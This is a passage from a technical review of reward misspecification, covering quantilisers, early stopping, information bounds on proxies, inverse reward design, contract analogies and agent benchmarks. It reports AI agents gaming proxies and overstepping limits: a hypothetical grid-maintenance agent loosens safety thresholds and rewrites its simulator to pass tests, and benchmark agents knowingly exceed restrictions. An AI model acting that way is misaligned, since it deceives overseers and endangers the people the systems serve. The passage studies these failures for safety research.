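In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, proposed a limit of this kind called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system meant to make money on the stock market, whose objective gives no weight to whether its trades cause a crash. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest proxy score. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human trader is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws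 one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the trader, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let p₀(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and p(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards everything below the cutoff and divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they sum to one. No action's probability can therefore exceed p₀(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy omits, which is zero or more. Then

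expected harm = Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(a) · c(a)

and the last sum is the expected harm under the base distribution. The proof assumes nothing about the harm except that it is never negative, so the designer doesn't need to know what is wrong with the proxy.

Suppose one in a million of the trader's plans would cause a crash costing $10 billion, for an expected harm of $10,000 per plan. If those plans are also the most profitable, a maximiser chooses one every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses one at most once in 10,000 times, so its expected harm is at most $1 million per plan.

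No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score than a quantiliser. If a rule gave some action *a* a probability above p₀(a)/q, a harm that only this action caused would break the limit. Each action's probability is therefore capped at p₀(a)/q, and the best way to raise the proxy is to give the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability, working down the ranking until the total reaches 1, as a quantiliser does. *When to use quantilization* makes the same argument in terms of the largest ratio between an action's probability under the rule and its probability under p₀.

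Best-of-*n* sampling also limits harm. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* draws, so it is at most *n* times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives the same harm limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but a slightly lower average rank, the 99th percentile instead of the 99.5th. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how a developer could build a quantiliser today by sampling from a language model that seems safe, using a reward model to estimate the cutoff score, and rejecting any output below it.

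Gans's three-output example shows how the choice of *q* matters. The third output is rare and has the highest proxy score but the lowest quality.

| *q* | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |

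With q = 0.51, the quantiliser does slightly better than the best KL penalty did, because it removes the second output while only doubling the probability of the third. With q below about 0.06, it does worse than no optimisation. The harm limit doesn't show this. At q = 0.1 it is ten times the base policy's 0.257 chance of an unacceptable output, which is more than 1, so it already rules nothing out. The limit is useful mainly against harms that are severe and very rare under the base distribution.

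### Safe bases, modest gains and repeated choices

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that designers need a distribution they could sample many times without getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write one down. The suggested substitute is a generative model trained on what people do, but such a model has its own errors. If it produces a crash plan once in 10,000 samples, where the real trader would do so once in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may choose one as often as once in a hundred times.

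A quantiliser is also unlikely to choose a plan that the base distribution almost never produces. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best hundredth of the trader's plans. To reliably find a plan that the trader would think of once in a billion times, it would need a *q* of about one in a billion, and the harm limit would then be a billion times the trader's. This restriction is partly intentional. MIRI's discussion describes a system meant to cure cancer that could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A quantiliser is unlikely to choose that plan if it has a very low probability in the base distribution, but an unusual plan that would really cure cancer may be just as rare.

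The risk of harm adds up over repeated choices. Over 1,000 plans, the trader has about a 0.1 percent chance of causing a crash, and the quantiliser has up to about a 10 percent chance. The limit on this risk gets much weaker if harm depends on a combination of choices, because two separate draws with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times more likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

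Designers can restore the limit by ranking whole sequences of actions and drawing one from the top 1%, but this gives up most of the gain in proxy score. For a plan with 100 independent steps, each with a proxy score that follows a bell curve, quantilising each step separately raises the average score per step by 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 when quantilising the whole plan.

An agent can also pick at random from the options that score well enough, then stick to its choice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, such as a robot that gets inflated readings in the shower. Its quantilising agent explores until it has visited every situation, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If 1,000 situations pass the threshold and ten of them are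 corrupt, the agent has a 1 percent chance of settling in a corrupt one, whereas a maximiser would choose the one with the most inflated reading. The method depends on good situations greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and on the agent being able to try them all safely.

### Hidden benefits and Carey's tests

The proof also requires that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower the true reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −*k* under the base distribution, the quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. If the hidden part can be positive or negative without limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

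An average can hide harms, because benefits offset them. Suppose half of the trader's ordinary plans have hidden effects worth +$100 and half have hidden effects worth −$100. The average is zero, so the trader looks harmless, but a quantiliser with *q* at or below 0.5 might draw only from the bad half. This is a serious objection for any system whose ordinary actions have large effects that the proxy does not measure.

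Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments. In one, a hopping robot had to stay upright and travel far, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, and the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. The third was a pinball game in which players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Carey collected human demonstrations, kept the fraction with the highest proxy scores, and trained networks to imitate them. Carey ranked whole episodes rather than individual steps, so the limit on harm was not multiplied at each step.

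In all three environments, agents trained to maximise the proxy got high proxy scores but low true rewards, and the quantilisers got higher true rewards. However, the quantilisers substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only environment that met the conditions of the guarantee. The number of demonstrations may partly explain this, since the top hundredth of the 380 pinball episodes is fewer than four episodes, compared with 38 for the 3,835 hopping episodes.

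### Why training turns against the true reward

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become. Designers can also limit how long training continues. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a stopping rule that requires no base distribution and no observer who can see things getting worse. The rule comes from a geometric account of overoptimisation in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. In this model, the chance of each next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

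Karwowski and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The points fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, so if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards increase at first.

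Then training reaches one of the solid's faces, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. Training can still raise the proxy by moving along the face, but this new direction may lower the true reward.

A walker in a field has the same problem. Suppose the true goal lies 30 degrees north of east and the walker's proxy is distance east. On open ground, walking 100 metres east brings 87 metres of progress towards the goal. The walker then meets a long fence that runs south and slightly east. Every 100 metres walked along it in that direction adds 17 metres of distance east, so the proxy keeps rising, but progress towards the goal falls by 34 metres. If the fence had slanted much more to the east, following it would have increased both.

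Whether the true reward falls therefore depends on both the angle of the face and the quality of the proxy. The smaller the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the fewer faces can cause training to lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that under steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy rises no faster per unit of distance after the path meets a new face than it did before. The path bends further from the proxy's own direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. The mechanism resembles the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the conflict began when spare resources ran out.

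Karwowski and colleagues measured the harm from over-optimising a proxy as "drop height", the highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. They rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They calculated drop height for 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and training method. The environments were gridworlds, cliffs from which the agent could slip, branching trees and randomly generated processes. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward with another random reward.

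The true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This is good evidence that overoptimisation can happen without an elaborate loophole, since nobody designed these environments to contain one. The figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because the experiments made their proxies by mixing in random numbers, which is not how engineers choose them. Drops were less severe when the agents gave less weight to later rewards.

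### When to stop

The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (highest possible gain per unit of distance)

where distance is the distance between occupancy measures, and the highest possible gain comes from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the current direction is at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from it. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so that training would continue exactly when it ought to stop.)

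For the walker, θ is 30 degrees and sin θ is 0.5. Every 100 metres of walking takes the walker 100 metres east on open ground but only 17 metres east along the fence. This is less than the 50 metres needed to continue, so the walker stops at the fence. If 100 metres along the fence took the walker 77 metres east, the walker would continue and gain at least 34 metres towards the goal.

If θ is correct, the true reward never falls before the rule stops training. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. Without shrinking gains, the rule still prevents the true reward from falling, but training may stop at a point with a lower worst-case reward. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that finds the policy with the best worst-case reward anywhere in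 the solid, which resembles the max-min training that Liu and colleagues later proposed.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it often gave up true reward. Karwowski and colleagues report that stopping early lost an average of about 10 percent of the true reward in the random processes, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in ordinary gridworlds and 44 percent in the cliff environments. In some runs, stopping early left the true reward higher than full optimisation would have. But more than 80 percent of the experiments had no drop to prevent, so the rule could only reduce the true reward or make no difference. The walker would also lose by stopping early if the goal were really 30 degrees south of east, because following the fence would then bring 64 metres of progress per 100 walked. Such a rule makes sense if a fall in the true reward would be much worse than a missed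 gain.

The rule also depends heavily on θ, the designer's limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. If the real angle is larger, the true reward can in the worst case fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive but trustworthy evaluation such as expert judgement. In a large environment, designers would also have to estimate occupancy measures from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

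The angle can differ greatly from the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues used, because the angle gives rare and common behaviour the same weight. In Gans's example, the agent makes a single decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probabilities of the three outputs. The correlation between proxy and quality under the base policy is 0.88, yet the angle is exactly 90 degrees. A designer who knew that angle could not improve quality with the stopping rule, although a quantiliser can raise it from 0.743 to 0.88. The quantiliser works because the bad output is rare, which the angle ignores.

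### How much a proxy would have to convey

Designers might instead try to describe what they want so well that unlimited optimisation becomes safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, estimates how much information this would take for consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the agent achieved it. With such an objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when an agent learns to imitate people.

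One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds so that fewer outages occur, and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

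Marklund and colleagues compare such an agent with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For the grid, it is the value of carrying on under present human management, since an agent that acts at random achieves almost nothing.
- The primordial value is the expected true reward when an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume that this is far lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

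They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected true reward is below some threshold *V* between these two values. They assume that the primordial value is at or slightly above zero, on a reward scale from −1 to 1.

The information a proxy carries about the true reward is their mutual information, measured in bits. It can't exceed the length of the message from which the agent builds the proxy. When a person says which of two outcomes is better, the answer conveys at most one bit, so a million such comparisons convey at most a million bits.

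The theorem states that an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy can stay at or above *V* only if

information ≥ (1/p) × [V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here *v* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged across the possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

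The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. With *V* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.001, it is about 4 bits. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which outcomes fall into 1/p groups and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the proxy must score a safe outcome highest in most of the groups.

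| Highest attainability, *p* | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits (half a megabyte) |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte) |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes |

### Where the large numbers come from

Half a gigabyte is far more than anyone has collected in preference comparisons, but it is small compared with the terabytes of text on which developers pretrain language models, a good deal of which concerns what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for the grid because they say that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

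This seems to confuse the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome with the number needed to describe that outcome in full. By their own analysis, the bracket depends on the first. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits. It takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They may well be that rare among all possible strings of sensor readings, because nearly all such strings are noise. But then a short rule, such as keeping the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, would exclude most of the bad strings.

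The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one blackout is terrible gives no information about the next. A short rule such as "avoid blackouts" therefore can't capture the rewards of many outcomes. Any outcome that the proxy doesn't specifically identify as good is, on average, as bad as an arbitrary one. This assumption is largely why a capable agent is dangerous in the model.

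A second theorem allows some generalisation by assuming that outcomes fall into known categories, that every outcome in a category has the same true reward, and that different categories remain independent. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the highest chance of reaching any one category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so the agent can bring about either every outcome in a category or none of them.

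That assumption is strange for a power grid. No agent could produce one exact sequence of sensor readings over a year, but a competent one could very probably produce *some* sequence in which the lights stay on and nothing else goes wrong. If all such sequences count as one category, *p* is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 4 bits.

The best reply is that the agent would already have to know the right categories. "No recorded outages" is easy to define, but it includes both a well-run grid and one whose safety thresholds have been loosened. Grouping outcomes by what people care about is most of the original problem. How much the theorem helps in practice therefore depends on how well a learned reward generalises as people would, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

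Two other assumptions matter. The first is that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable, although people form many of their preferences in response to what is possible. The second is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the proxy depends only on the outcome. This excludes the side-effect penalties proposed by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues, which compare an action with doing nothing. In the grid example, doing nothing is safe, but a proxy that meets the second assumption can't refer to it.

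Marklund and colleagues recommend research on proxies that change during use. Designers could give feedback as they watch the agent, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it might learn some preferences from its surroundings. They also note that many AI systems stop training early and then run with fixed parameters. Such systems do not explicitly maximise an objective during use, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they are safe.

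### Why some optimisation beats none

Their result on limited capability, Goldilocks' law, requires fewer assumptions about rewards. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then maximises the proxy under the usual KL penalty. The optimisation pressure, *s*, is 1 divided by the penalty weight λ.

Suppose the proxy is a small multiple, *m*, of the true reward plus independent noise. At s = 0, the true reward rises with *s* at a rate equal to *m* times its variance among the starting policies. The noise does not affect this initial rate because it is as likely to favour good policies as bad ones. So a little optimisation helps whenever some starting policies are better than others, even if *m* is arbitrarily small and the proxy carries very little information.

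The improvement can also be arbitrarily small. With *m* at 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among the policies, the initial rate of improvement is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 per unit of pressure. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, whose errors are unrelated to what people want. The outage count has no such guarantee, but it would probably help at low pressure too, since an agent that could fix ordinary bugs but not alter the simulator would have to reduce outages in mostly honest ways.

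### What designers must know in advance

| Proposal | What designers must know | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | How much harm the base distribution does, including harms that benefits conceal | Expected harm is up to 1/q times a larger number than they thought |
| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | The true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule |
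| Limited capability (Marklund and colleagues) | The level of capability at which this particular proxy becomes dangerous | Too low a limit wastes most of the benefit, and too high a limit permits catastrophe |

The quantiliser's requirement is the easiest to check because people can observe the relevant behaviour before they optimise anything. Even so, they would need to observe about 3 million actions without harm to be 95 percent confident that harm occurs less than once in a million actions. Estimating the angle means judging the proxy in every kind of situation the agent could bring about, including those that no existing policy reaches. The capability level at which optimisation becomes dangerous is harder still to find. Developers can raise the limit gradually and watch for problems, but Pan and colleagues found that behaviour sometimes changed abruptly as networks grew, so the last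 safe level may look much like the ones before it.

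## Inverse reward design: treating the stated reward as evidence

Quantilisers, early stopping and capability limits all take the proxy as given and restrict how hard an agent optimises it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the designer's choice of proxy as evidence about the true objective. Designers typically write a reward, watch how the agent behaves in a few environments, and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. The final reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments, but poor evidence about anything those environments lacked, because nobody would have noticed a mistake there.

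"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her proxy reward matches her true objective only on the kinds of terrain she considered. It has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

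### From the stated reward to the true one

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Bayes' rule turns this around. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward, then raises the probability of those that would have made the stated reward a good choice:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β·V(w, stated reward)) / Σ exp(β·V(w, r))

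Here *w* is a candidate true reward and P(w) is its prior probability. V(w, r) is how well an agent following the reward *r* would do in the training environment, as measured by *w*. The sum covers every *r* the designer could have stated, so the fraction is the probability that a designer who wanted *w* would have stated this reward. A higher β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a long way over six cells of dirt and a shortcut over two cells of dirt and two of grass. Dirt costs 1 per cell. Alice states that grass costs 5, which sends the robot the long way, but she could have stated 1, which would have sent it through the shortcut. If grass really costs 5, the long way costs 6 and the shortcut 12, so with β = 1 she would state 5 about 99.8 percent of the time. If grass really costs 1, the shortcut costs only 4, and she would state 5 about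 12 percent of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, her statement raises the probability that grass really costs 5 to 89 percent.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100. Neither training route crosses lava, so the fraction in the formula is the same for all three values, and each keeps its probability of one third. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the stated reward, though it learned a fair amount about grass.

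On a new map, the direct route has four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour has eight cells of dirt.

| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −104 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +100 | +96 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −104 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. So does a robot that maximises the average over the three possibilities, because the average value of lava is also 0. Uncertainty doesn't change the robot's route unless the robot is also cautious, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Liu and colleagues' method for training traffic controllers also guards against the worst plausible reward, but it identifies plausible rewards by their correlation with the proxy.

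Worst-case planning needs a reference point for comparing candidate rewards. Adding 200 to both routes' scores under one candidate would not change which route scores higher under it, but it could change which candidate counts as the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by measuring each candidate relative to the average behaviour that the stated reward produced in training.

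### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. Apart from the targets, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the agent entered a lava cell.

In two simpler versions, the agent had ready-made terrain indicators. One version included an indicator for lava, but training did not establish a reliable weight for it. The other modelled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training maps equally well, so the cautious agent went to targets on which both sensors agreed.

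In the harder versions, the agent had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so the value of lava was whatever the fitted formula gave. Many other linear formulas would have produced the same behaviour on familiar terrain but valued lava differently, and the cautious agent avoided cells whose value differed between these formulas.

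Agents using inverse reward design avoided lava substantially better than agents that followed the stated reward literally, and they did about as well with raw observations as with indicators. Both methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. If the classifier labels a lava cell as a target, the agent loses most of the information that would show the cell is unfamiliar.

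The experiments show that the inference can work, but they don't test its assumption about designers. The experimenters assigned the stated rewards, at random in the simpler versions, and did not study how people choose them. They also selected the planning method by comparing several on the two simpler versions, so the results on those versions are somewhat inflated. Lava covered only one cell in twenty, so a detour was usually available.

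### Missing features, excessive caution and computing costs

The true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain only as red, green and blue values. A reward that is a weighted sum of these values probably can't express what Alice wants, however well the robot reasons about the weights.

The cautious agent also avoids good things that are new to it. If the unfamiliar cell held a pot of gold instead of lava, the table would be the same and the agent would still take the detour. In a place where almost everything is new, it might do very little.

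The update also takes a lot of computation. The sum in the formula covers every reward the designer could have stated, and the agent has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. One approximates the sum with a random sample of rewards. The other treats the stated reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and then applies a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations. Both still involve explicit planning, which is hard to scale to complex environments.

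Asking the designer questions can reduce the uncertainty. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent chooses informative pairs of reward functions for the designer to compare, including ones that produce mediocre behaviour. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. But if the comparisons concern only maps without lava, the designer's answers can't show how the reward should value lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the agent treats them all as evidence about one true reward. Including one map where avoiding lava matters would then supply the missing information.

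### An agent that knows its objective is a proxy

Inverse reward design requires the agent to know where the designer tested the reward. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent should act differently even if it knows only that its objective is a proxy of the kind that goes wrong when maximised.

The true objective equals the proxy plus an error. If the agent considers every possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average and the agent maximises the proxy as before. The averaging robot drove into lava for the same reason. But people who warn of Goodhart's law usually mean that maximising the proxy would turn out worse than some default behaviour, not just that an error exists. This is true only if the proxy overrates the maximising plan, relative to the default, by more than that plan's advantage in proxy score. This condition rules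 out many errors without ruling out their opposites, so the remaining errors no longer cancel.

Suppose a default, a moderate and an extreme plan have proxy scores of 0, 4 and 10. Their true values differ from these scores by either 0, −1 and −15 or 0, +1 and +15, with equal probability. The extreme plan has the highest expected value, 10, so the agent picks it. Once the agent knows that the extreme plan is worse than the default, only the first set of differences is possible. The true values are then 0, 3 and −5, and the agent picks the moderate plan.

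But this knowledge applies only to the plan that maximises the proxy. If there were a fourth plan with a proxy score of 9.9 and an unrelated error that averages zero, the agent would choose it instead. To avoid this, the agent needs to know how the errors on different plans are related, which depends on what the proxy leaves out.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

People who work for others also receive incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but such contracts are rarely possible. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

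Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, careful drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, so a misspecified reward is routine and not just a sign of poor engineering. Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later made a similar proposal to revise a proxy over time.

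Their main example is a worker paid for each box moved across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract does not mention vases, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Courts and social norms add implied terms to human contracts, so a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

An agent using inverse reward design would probably avoid the vase too, but only because it was unfamiliar, and it would avoid a harmless sheet of newspaper for the same reason. The worker can tell the two apart, and knows that the vase matters less if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on the norms behind such judgements. They propose that an AI system should predict which actions a community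 would judge wrongful and penalise those actions when choosing what to do.

This would help with Armstrong's problem, because a norm against breaking things applies to many plans at once. But predicted disapproval is another proxy, and an agent optimised against it might find harmful actions that the predictor misses. Contract law has a further check, since a court can examine what the worker actually did.

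*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, relate alignment to implied authority, the legal idea that an agent may have powers its instructions don't state. They argue that computer scientists have neglected other parts of agency law, especially loyalty and the treatment of third parties.

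### Language models as a source of unstated terms

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want, so it might supply the implied terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this on actual contracts. They removed a term that the parties had negotiated, described a dispute in which it would matter, and asked members of the public, lawyers and six language models to choose the missing term from four options. Across three contracts, members of the public were right 55 percent of the time, lawyers nearly 60 percent and the models 88 percent. On 119 recent contracts, the models scored 87 percent.

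Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. The models still scored 68 percent on the first three contracts when they saw only the titles. Among the 119 contracts, they were right 93.6 percent of the time when the missing term matched the usual default and 59.8 percent when it did not. All six models missed the same five terms, each of which apparently reversed a convention. One let a licensee sublicense to anybody without asking. A designer could therefore expect good guesses only about ordinary wishes, and consulting several models would provide limited protection against wrong guesses about unusual ones.

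*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose among robot rewards that fit the same demonstrations. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee and says "Stay away". One language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what to avoid, such as the laptop. Another then lists which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter. Training penalises the learned reward for changing when the other numbers change. The method did up to 15 percent better than earlier ones that learn from language and demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

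This removes uncertainty that a cautious planner would have kept. If the language model wrongly lists lava as irrelevant, training pushes lava's weight towards zero and the robot may drive through it. Hwang and colleagues partly guard against such mistakes by using a penalty instead of deleting the numbers.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) takes the opposite approach and adds constraints. Its safety filter turns common-sense rules, such as not moving a cup of water above a laptop, into limits on the robot's motion. These limits apply whatever task the robot is performing, but they cover only hazards the system recognises.

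### Recognising a constraint and respecting it

Current language models can recognise lava without Alice telling them about it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models text versions of several gridworlds without explaining the goal, the rewards or the symbols. The models correctly identified the tiles marked L as lava. Yet in the gridworld that tests whether an agent copes with a changed layout, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 out of a maximum of about 40, and the best of the four models averaged −7. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini chose where to go but misjudged its position and moved up into the lava, a mistake that inferring the right reward would not have prevented.

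Office and household tasks involve less obvious constraints. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implies keeping active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. Models often failed by acting without first looking for relevant information. They could not ask the user questions, and the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the score does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

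In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 110 harmless-sounding requests in simulated workplaces. In one, a user asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent should keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each model tried every task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe. For each task with at least one unsafe attempt, Li and colleagues classified the cause of one such attempt.

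| Model | Safe on all five attempts | Tasks failed | Broke a restriction it had found | Overextended an approval | Missed an unwritten limit | Did not find the key record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 30 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | 69 | 28 | 10 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 84 | 37 | 10 | 36 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 100 | 41 | 8 | 46 | 5 |

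These tasks were also unusually hard, because Li and colleagues kept only those that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The causes of failure are more informative than the overall rates. The weaker models often missed limits that nobody had written down, the problem that inverse reward design and implied terms address. GPT-6 Astra failed 9 of the 49 tasks with unwritten limits, but 21 of the 61 with limits stated explicitly in the workplace records. In all 21, it had found the relevant restriction or approval and still went beyond it.

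Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, asked 13 models to write programs subject to unstated regulations and found a similar problem. The larger models wrote programs that worked better but frequently prioritised completing the task over complying with the regulations. Such an agent needs a stronger incentive to respect constraints, as well as better guesses about what those constraints are.

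## Molecules, proteins and robot motions optimised in a predictive model

Unlike workplace rules, which an AI agent can read and still break, the laws of physics always hold. A molecule that no chemical reaction produces cannot be made, however well it scores. Designers still lose sight of such constraints because they search in a model of the world instead of testing real designs, which is slow and expensive. The true objective is how well a design performs once built, and the proxy is the performance the model predicts.

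### Fitting a model, searching it and building the result

Engineers fit a model to designs that they have already measured, search for the design with the highest predicted score, and build it. If the model is a neural network, the search is often gradient ascent. It starts from a known design *x*, finds the small change that raises the prediction *f* fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats:

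x(t+1) = x(t) + η · ∇f(x(t))

Here η sets the size of the step.

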